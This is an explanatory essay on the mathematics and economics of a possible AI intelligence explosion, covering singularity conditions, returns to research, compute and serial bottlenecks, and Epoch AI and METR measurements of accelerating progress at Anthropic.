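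Yet population growth had begun to slow much earlier. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), it peaked at 2.2 percent a year in 1962 and 1963 and has since halved. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, from about 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. Because actual growth in the early 1960s was well above the formula's rate, population rose above the forecast and stayed there for years even as growth slowed. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was still doing well about thirty years after the slowdown began.

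The fit failed because part of the feedback loop broke. The paper's explanation was that more people meant more cooperation and know-how, which in turn meant more people. More people may well still mean more cooperation and know-how, but people stopped turning better living conditions into larger families. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. This change could not have been predicted from the 24 estimates, because they covered a period when the loop still worked.

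Yakovenko has repeated the exercise with data up to 2023. He plots 1/N, where N is population, so that hyperbolic growth towards infinity appears as a straight line falling to zero on the date of the singularity. From about 1800 to 2000 the line is nearly straight and would reach zero in 2030 if extended. After 2000 it bends away from zero. He also finds that the pattern dates only from around 1700, when the Industrial Revolution was beginning, rather than from two thousand years ago.

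A curve can fit past data well and still leave the date of the singularity uncertain. Yakovenko describes an earlier study in which Johansen and Sornette could fit data up to 2000 with a singularity in 2030, 2040 or 2050 by changing the exponent slightly each time. Predicted dates remain uncertain even when the curve is modified to stay finite. Yakovenko's modified curve has world population peaking at about 8.2 billion in 2030, whereas the United Nations projection that Our World in Data cites has it peaking at 10.4 billion in 2086.

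People who build such models of AI expect them to stop matching reality before the date of the singularity, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Li and colleagues report that another group of modellers, Chan and colleagues, read "infinite progress in finite time" in the same way. So the infinity is not a good objection to a model. A hyperbola can still be the best description of a long stretch of growth, and it worked for population while numbers rose about tenfold, from 0.6 billion around 1700 to 6 billion in 2000. But the equation can't be used to predict where it will stop working.

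### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With the equation dA/dt = kA^r, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces kA^r with a general rule, f(A), which gives the speed of progress at each level of capability. At that speed, a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for every level from the starting point A₀ to infinity gives the length of the whole climb:

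t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to be positive at every level, since progress would otherwise stop before A reached infinity. If A starts at 1 and f(A) = A^1.5, the total is two years, as in the first table. If f(A) = A, the running total is the logarithm of A, which rises slowly but without limit, so A never reaches infinity.

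Some rules fall between these two. Take

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. The growth rate now rises as A rises, so growth is faster than any exponential. But the running total is the logarithm of the logarithm of A, which still passes every limit if A goes high enough, so there is no singularity. Growth of this kind is doubly exponential: A = A₀^(e^t). If A starts at 2 and t is in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. It is finite on every date, however late.

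The gap between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow. Replacing log A with (log A)^1.01 brings the singularity back. Ord nevertheless thinks that A log A could describe a real process if the two factors had separate causes. For example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to log A, total progress would follow A log A. He adds that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily push the process out of this gap.

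Ord later found that Kurzweil had made the same suggestion in 2003, in a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Kurzweil preferred A log A to exponents above 1 because it avoids the infinity, and he found it hard to explain how people could get "infinite knowledge" out of "a finite world".

A rising growth rate therefore does not prove that a process is heading for a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than exponential growth, but the measure would still be finite at every future date. A finite record cannot show whether a process is heading for a singularity without further assumptions, because the blow-up condition depends on growth at every level of capability up to infinity.

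### How long each step takes

In these equations every gain, however small, speeds up progress immediately, but in AI development a team designs, trains and tests a model before using it to help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

The singularity disappears if growth happens in steps at fixed intervals rather than continuously. With r = 2, k = 1 a year and a starting value of 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one year. Suppose instead that improvement arrives once a year, and each step adds A² to A. After one year A is 2. After that it is 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. A grows very quickly but stays finite, because only a finite number of steps occur before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large.

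Making them shorter can. Ord's Singularity Theorem says that a process made of separate steps reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two things are true:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, even with infinitely many steps;
- the gains from the steps add up to more than any limit.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into infinitely many parts. Generation times that shrink towards zero may still fail to meet it, because they may shrink too slowly. Steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to a total that grows without limit, while steps of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years.

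The second condition is weak, since each step can add the same amount as the last, or even less, as long as the sum of the gains has no limit. But both conditions must hold. Steps at intervals of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on never produce a singularity, however large they are, while modest, equal steps do if each takes half as long as the one before.

In 1985, Solomonoff built a simple model of runaway growth in which AI takes over the work of speeding up computers. In Ord's version, the doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, which adds up to four years. This is the same series as in Chalmers's strict sense of the singularity.

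Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because factories and tests need some minimum time. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but takes a month, as does every later one. Six doublings fit into the first four years, so computers are 64 times as fast as at the start on the date when the original model reaches infinity. Eighteen fit into five years, by which time computers are about 260,000 times as fast. Growth from the sixth doubling on is exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year, so there is no singularity.

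If the shortest possible generation time were six months instead of one month, the model would give only a 16-fold gain by year four, and by year five a 64-fold gain instead of a 260,000-fold one. The first three doublings are identical in both cases, so an observer could not tell them apart until three and a half years had passed.

Moravec improved on the model in 1999 and 2003. He found that the waits between generations can add up to a finite total even if computers don't double in speed each time. This happens if the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth sixteen times and so on, but not if they are only two, three and four times as fast. Ord regards all these models as instructive but impractical. Keeping up the pace of chip improvement has taken more and more researchers and money, and manufacturers cannot bring a new kind of chip into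 production arbitrarily fast.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which people quote much more often. If a laboratory releases a new model every six months, and successive models improve on their predecessors by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time falls from six months to three, then to a month and a half, then to about three weeks. These figures halve each time, as Solomonoff's do, but there is no singularity because each release still takes six months. A falling doubling time shows only that growth is faster than exponential. Ord therefore suggests that it may be good policy to require leading AI laboratories to report their generation times.

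Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another method. They keep the continuous equation but assume that an improvement helps the researchers only after a fixed delay. They prove that any delay, however short, removes the singularity. With a delay of three months and an exponent of about 1.4, the logarithm of capability would eventually double about every six months, so a hundredfold gain would become a ten-thousandfold gain half a year later. They note that the proof does not cover a system with a second feedback channel that works instantly.

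The theorem also shows that the infinite population von Foerster projected for 2026 was impossible, whatever happened to birth rates. A child needs well over a decade to become a parent, so only a few generations could fit between 1960 and 2026, and no woman can have infinitely many children.

Ord's classification depends on what happens as time or capability grows without limit. An obvious objection is that a theorem about infinity has little practical importance if nobody expects infinity. Ord accepts part of this objection, and can only hope that the same divisions are useful in a finite world. They are probably most useful as a guide to what to measure.

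### The same progress on different scales

All of this assumes that A is a sensible measure of capability, but capability can be measured in many ways. As with chess ratings, progress that is exponential on one scale is a straight line on another that takes its logarithm, and both descriptions are correct.

A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. If A goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date. People who disagree about whether to use a measure or its logarithm can therefore still agree on whether the process has a singularity, though they may disagree on whether it grows faster than exponentially.

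That agreement disappears when one of the scales has a maximum. Suppose an AI system completes 90 percent of some set of tasks correctly, and the figure rises by two percentage points a year. On that scale, progress is linear and ends at 100 percent after five years. Now measure the same system by the average number of tasks it attempts for each failure:

| Year | Success rate | Tasks per failure |
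|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The right-hand column is a hyperbola of the kind that von Foerster fitted to population, but here the infinity could actually occur, and it would mean only that the system had stopped making mistakes on these tasks. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measure. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it, while the singularity at the centre remains.

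This is relevant to one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the "time horizon". METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses it to estimate the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Ord argues that the time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer work in the test, at any length, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or at original thinking. Another system might do much harder work with far less computing power.

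The same caution applies to measures of efficiency. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. On other problems, performance might level off no matter how much effective computing power a developer has. So even a completed singularity in efficiency might not produce a machine that is better than people at everything.

### From acceleration to a plateau

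Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around its model, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving the way developers train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. Faster AI researchers might shorten any of these loops considerably without eliminating the minimum time each one needs.

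On that basis he describes an intelligence explosion in four phases:

1. Human researchers do the work, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times shorten, so the growth rate rises. Growth in this phase is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. If each trip round the loop still improves capability by the same proportion, growth settles into a new and much faster exponential.
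4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

Solomonoff's model, with a one-month minimum on doubling time, goes through the second and third phases. Doublings become more frequent for nearly four years and then occur every month. The model has no ceiling on growth, so it never reaches the fourth phase.

Ord finds this sequence quite plausible, but it depends on the proportional gain in the third phase. If each step added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. The ceiling is also uncertain. Ord lists several limits that might stop an explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, such as the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and a lack of training data on things that people rarely write down. An explosion could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Some writers assume that only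 the limits of intelligence would stop it, and so they imagine a machine that reasons perfectly.

A steady tenfold speed-up would leave the shape of the growth curve unchanged, but it would still produce ten years of progress at the human pace every year.

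## What could speed up or stall AI-driven AI research

In Ord's four phases, growth speeds up when AI takes over the work of AI researchers. That work runs in a cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as a new rule for filtering the text a model learns from, and writes code to try it. The team trains one small model with the change and one without it, and compares the two. It then combines the ideas that worked and spends months training a large model. Engineers train that model further on particular skills and write the software that lets it search files or run programs. If the model is good at writing code and planning experiments, the company uses copies of it to work on the next cycle.

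*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The workforce can grow even if the models don't become more capable, because an algorithm that halves the computing power a model needs lets a company run twice as many copies on the same chips. Other technologies have loops too. For example, better computer chips run better chip-design tools. People disagree about whether the loop in AI is strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more chips or human staff.

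### Software, chips and factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training data and tools around the model. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so that each chip computes more. In the chip-production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories to produce more chips.

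| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | |
| Chip technology | many months to fit out factories and produce a stock of new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

The percentages are the three writers' own judgements. They apply only once AI does all the work in a loop, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

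Software research is the fastest feedback loop but the least likely to sustain itself, because it depends on a supply of new ideas, which may run short. Factories depend less on ideas, because doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and better robot designs would add to that growth. Chip research lies in between. Historically, each doubling of research inputs has produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar, though the figure would be lower if only the cognitive work doubled.

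Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate software research before chip design or manufacturing. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip engineers learn much of their trade from one another, at firms that don't build AI, and they have to test their work in the physical world. Factory work also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

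Each loop would eventually run into physical limits. The three writers guess that software alone could multiply effective computing power by about ten trillion before that happens. If recent trends held, that would bring about four jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. Better chips might add two more. Nobody has tested these trends anywhere near that scale, so the figures mainly show that the writers don't expect physical limits to stop the software loop early.

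### The standard model

To work out how strong a loop has to be, economists use a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a developer gets from a given stock of chips. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the pace.

The exponent λ measures crowding. Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the speed of progress. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.52 times as fast.

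The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up easy improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data. With a fixed human staff, each doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate by 29 percent if β = 0.5 and by 46 percent if β = 0.9. Companies have offset this slowdown by hiring.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of researchers is then the number of copies that the company can run, which is its stock of chips, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software:

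L = C × A

Substituting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this becomes the equation dA/dt = kA^r from the previous section, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce but also makes further progress harder, so growth runs away only if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

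The table compares two cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Second doubling | 0.93 years | 1.23 years |
| Tenth doubling | 0.54 years | 6.5 years |
| First ten doublings together | 7.5 years | 30 years |

If ideas get harder to find at the slower rate, progress accelerates and the model reaches infinity after about fifteen years. At the faster rate, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before, so progress slows.

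A feedback loop that fades could still cause an upheaval, because handing research over to AI greatly speeds up progress at the start. Suppose efficiency had been tripling every year, and automation suddenly gives a company the equivalent of 100 times its previous research staff. With λ = 0.6, progress becomes about 16 times as fast. If β is 0.9, progress starts slowing at once, but by the time it returns to its old pace, efficiency has risen 10,000-fold in under three years. Without automation, that gain would have taken more than eight years.

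### Estimating the returns to research

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A software-only explosion can happen only if it is above 1. Economists can estimate the ratio without knowing λ or β separately because, in the model, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort if both have grown at steady rates.

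Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take both growth rates to be a tripling each year, which puts the returns at exactly 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, and gets 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates:

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
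|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, adjusted for other software gains | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The range for language models lies entirely above the threshold of 1, and all the other ranges include 1.

The answer also depends heavily on the choice of data. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 1.5-fold, for training small models, to tenfold, for all AI software. If research effort triples each year, those figures imply returns to that effort of about 0.4 and 2.1. Progress would fade quickly at the lower value and accelerate explosively at the higher one.

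Even a precise value for the ratio would not give a date. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the returns are 1.2. If the first doubling takes one year, the model reaches infinity about fifteen years after that doubling begins. Halving both exponents leaves the returns at 1.2 but lengthens the wait to about 29 years.

In autumn 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued that an explosion is unlikely. They found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the last. They concluded from their own model of the loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is good evidence that β is above zero, which almost everyone who uses the standard model already assumes. It makes an explosion less likely, but doesn't rule one out unless β is also larger than λ.

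### Adding money and the rest of the economy

Even if the software loop falls short of the threshold on its own, it might be part of a larger loop that passes it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors at once. In the model, automation strengthens growth because discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

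Cunningham and colleagues use this framework to derive a condition in which the strengths of the separate loops are added together. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade on its own because it is below the threshold of 1. If AI revenue also buys chips, and that loop has a strength of 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

The working paper's best-known result comes from a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. This result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that AI does all the software research, and the simulation doesn't show whether or when companies will reach that point. The calibration also relies on recent trends in AI progress, which would have to continue far beyond anything yet observed. The pace of automation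 matters as well, since the paper's abstract says that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

By Ord's theorem, reaching infinity at a finite date also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. That seems especially unlikely for the loop that runs through money and chips, since six years allow only a few rounds of factory building. The simulation is more useful as an argument that weak loops can add up to a strong one than as a forecast of a singularity in six years.

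### Tasks that only people can do

The standard model treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

His own model divides AI research into many tasks. It separates progress in capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers never grows.

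In Thorstad's bottleneck example, the one-tenth of the work that stayed slow limited the overall speed-up to ten times. Tadepalli's model gives the same limit if researchers need every task in fixed proportions. In his central case, researchers can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, which raises the limit to about 370 times. If people's share of the tasks falls from a tenth to a twentieth, the limit rises to about 2,200 times. So an explosion can occur without AI ever taking over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

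No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can already do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that longer tasks are harder and that an AI can do every task up to a certain length. He uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate how much research AI takes over as the horizon increases. In his central estimate, AI takes over about 60 percent of the remaining human work with each doubling of the horizon. Counting only software gains, he estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The returns for efficiency are the 1.07 in the table above.

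He ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs only reflect the spread of published estimates. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of runs. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

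The estimate for capability looks too optimistic, because it measures the difficulty of a task by its length. Deciding which of three research directions to follow may take an experienced scientist an hour, but it may be harder for AI than a week of routine programming. Researchers call this kind of judgement "taste", and it is the usual example of a task that is hard to automate. If people still have to do a few short tasks like this, the human share of the work will stop shrinking, even if AI can complete longer and longer tasks.

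Software progress can stall in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half of the computing power, even cutting one part's use to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole process. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as in making a program run faster, and less with the basic design of a model. The likely result is a "growth spurt" that ends unless AI learns to improve the other part too.

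### Chips for experiments and training

Researchers have to test an idea for a better algorithm before it is of much use, and tests require chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to the final training of its models. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

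How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI research depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this by fitting two models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. According to Tadepalli, the estimates range from researchers being useless without more chips to researchers and chips substituting well for each other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

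Much of the disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month, and its software becomes twice as efficient. If researchers can learn what they need from models of the same quality as before, each experiment now needs half the chips, and the company can run 2,000. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. If an experiment is informative only when it uses, say, a thousandth of the computing power of the company's largest training run, the company can still run only 1,000, however efficient its software becomes. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments.

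One proposal is that AI companies could measure how much research progress depends on staff and on computing power by giving teams random amounts of each. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

Final training could also run short of chips. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones. Companies may therefore get the full benefit of better algorithms only if they also keep adding chips. In an extreme version of this idea, capability equals the computing power used for training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the level of the computing power. If computing power is 10, raising quality from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the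 company buys more chips.

Companies may well have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would probably look for other kinds of algorithms, but nobody knows how many they would find. Tadepalli's model leaves out both experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for either would prevent an intelligence explosion.

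Data might also run short. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Better filtering of training text probably gives only a one-time gain. The practice tasks that developers use in later training are more promising for AI-driven research, because AI systems could help design them and so ease part of the shortage.

### Work that has to happen in order

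Even with unlimited chips, some research steps have to wait for others. With λ = 0.6, the standard model implies that a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, finishing a year's work in a little over two hours. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Some calculations in an experiment need the results of earlier ones, and more chips can't shorten that chain. Researchers must also avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit the pieces together.

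Trammell therefore adds to the standard model a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once with current tools. Better tools raise the limit. If the limit grows as fast as the workforce, the standard result still holds. If it grows more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology advances, an explosion happens later. If it only keeps up with the technology, automation can speed up progress but can't make it accelerate indefinitely.

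AI researchers may be easier to organise than people. New copies start with the same knowledge, so they don't need years of training, and they can share code and records. But identical copies share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks automation will probably still cause a technological explosion. He also says hardly anyone has studied how fast the limit on the number of useful researchers rises, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

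Training is the clearest example of a step that adding researchers can't remove. If a leading model always took three months to train, Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity. But if each three-month cycle doubled the software's efficiency, efficiency would still grow sixteenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold in recent years.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Because so many things could slow the loop, Cunningham and colleagues try to measure all of it at once. They ask how much a better model would have to speed up research for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure how good a model is with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

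One estimate from past data is that tripling the efficiency of AI software raises the resulting model's score by about seven points. If returns to research are 1, efficiency triples again at the same pace only if research effort has also tripled. To keep that pace, a seven-point gain must therefore triple effective research, which works out to an increase of about 15 percent per point, compounded continuously. If each point adds more than that, progress accelerates.

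They then estimate the actual figure from two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent a point, well short of 15 percent.

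The true average is probably lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and speeding up engineers' work speeds up research by a smaller amount, because research also needs chips. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points together made staff only 10 percent more productive and the last eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. The last eight would then be worth about 16 percent each, slightly above the threshold. According to the paper, the figure has probably been increasing, and AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration but could begin to do so soon.

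Two of its nine authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calculation "very loose" in a research note published by METR (2026). They think a rapid but short-lived acceleration is quite possible, but they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long one. Their largest uncertainty is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. AI companies could reduce it by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

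## What measurements of AI progress show so far

On a capabilities index such as the ECI, steady progress looks like a straight line, with the best model gaining about the same number of points every year. Even that is fast, because by one estimate seven points correspond to a threefold gain in software efficiency. An intelligence explosion would make the line curve upwards ever more steeply, since each better model would speed up the research that leads to the next. The invented figures in this table show why the difference is hard to see early on.

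| Points gained in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One-time speed-up | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rising growth rate | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

A one-time speed-up and a rising growth rate give the same numbers for the first two years. Even a rate that rises for many years needn't mean an explosion, because a company could gain 10, 20, 40 and 80 points in successive years by spending more and more on chips and staff. In a self-sustaining loop, the rate would keep rising even if the company stopped adding chips or staff, because AI would be doing the research.

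### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examines four measures of progress for signs of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of programming problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. The time horizon tends to grow exponentially, so the analysis uses its logarithm.

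Epoch AI's researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Von Foerster's formula had shown that a good fit to past data can prove little, and the researchers judged their curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added the next data point and repeated the test.

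Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictor was not a hyperbola but a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line did best, but a change would be hard to detect because only about a year of results comes from before reasoning models.

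This looks like a one-time speed-up, and people caused it. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that he and his colleagues first became confident in mid-2023 that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. Studies were still finding no clear benefit from AI on engineering work in early 2025, so AI systems could not have contributed much to the discovery.

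The recent speed-up may also be temporary, because its cause may not last. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model practises on problems, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Suppose a company's total computing power triples every year, and over two years the company raises the share it spends on reinforcement learning from 1 percent to 50 percent. Computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 450-fold. After that the share can at most double, so growth soon falls back to threefold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post published after METR updated its measure in early 2026, time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. For the reason above, the post forecast that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

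Epoch AI adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and AI companies have deliberately trained their models on such work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Epoch AI worked with the results of released models, while METR had access to unreleased information from Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied the company's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models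 About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The public has never used the newest models in this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes data from new unreleased models. The blog thezvi points out that someone looking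 only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

Other ways of doing the calculation give quite different answers:

| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 times (interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, across alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
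| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would account for part of the apparent acceleration and weaken the main result. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them less reliable but leave the main result mostly intact.

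METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They guess that AI is responsible for most of it, perhaps 80 percent. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, simply subtracting AI's 80 percent share of the increase suggests that Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without any help from AI.

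The 80 percent is much less certain than the 1.9. METR explains, in a text that uncutnews reprints in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research yields diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. To cause one, some other input would probably have had to increase remarkably, and the work that AI does is an obvious candidate. But that is partly an argument by elimination, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

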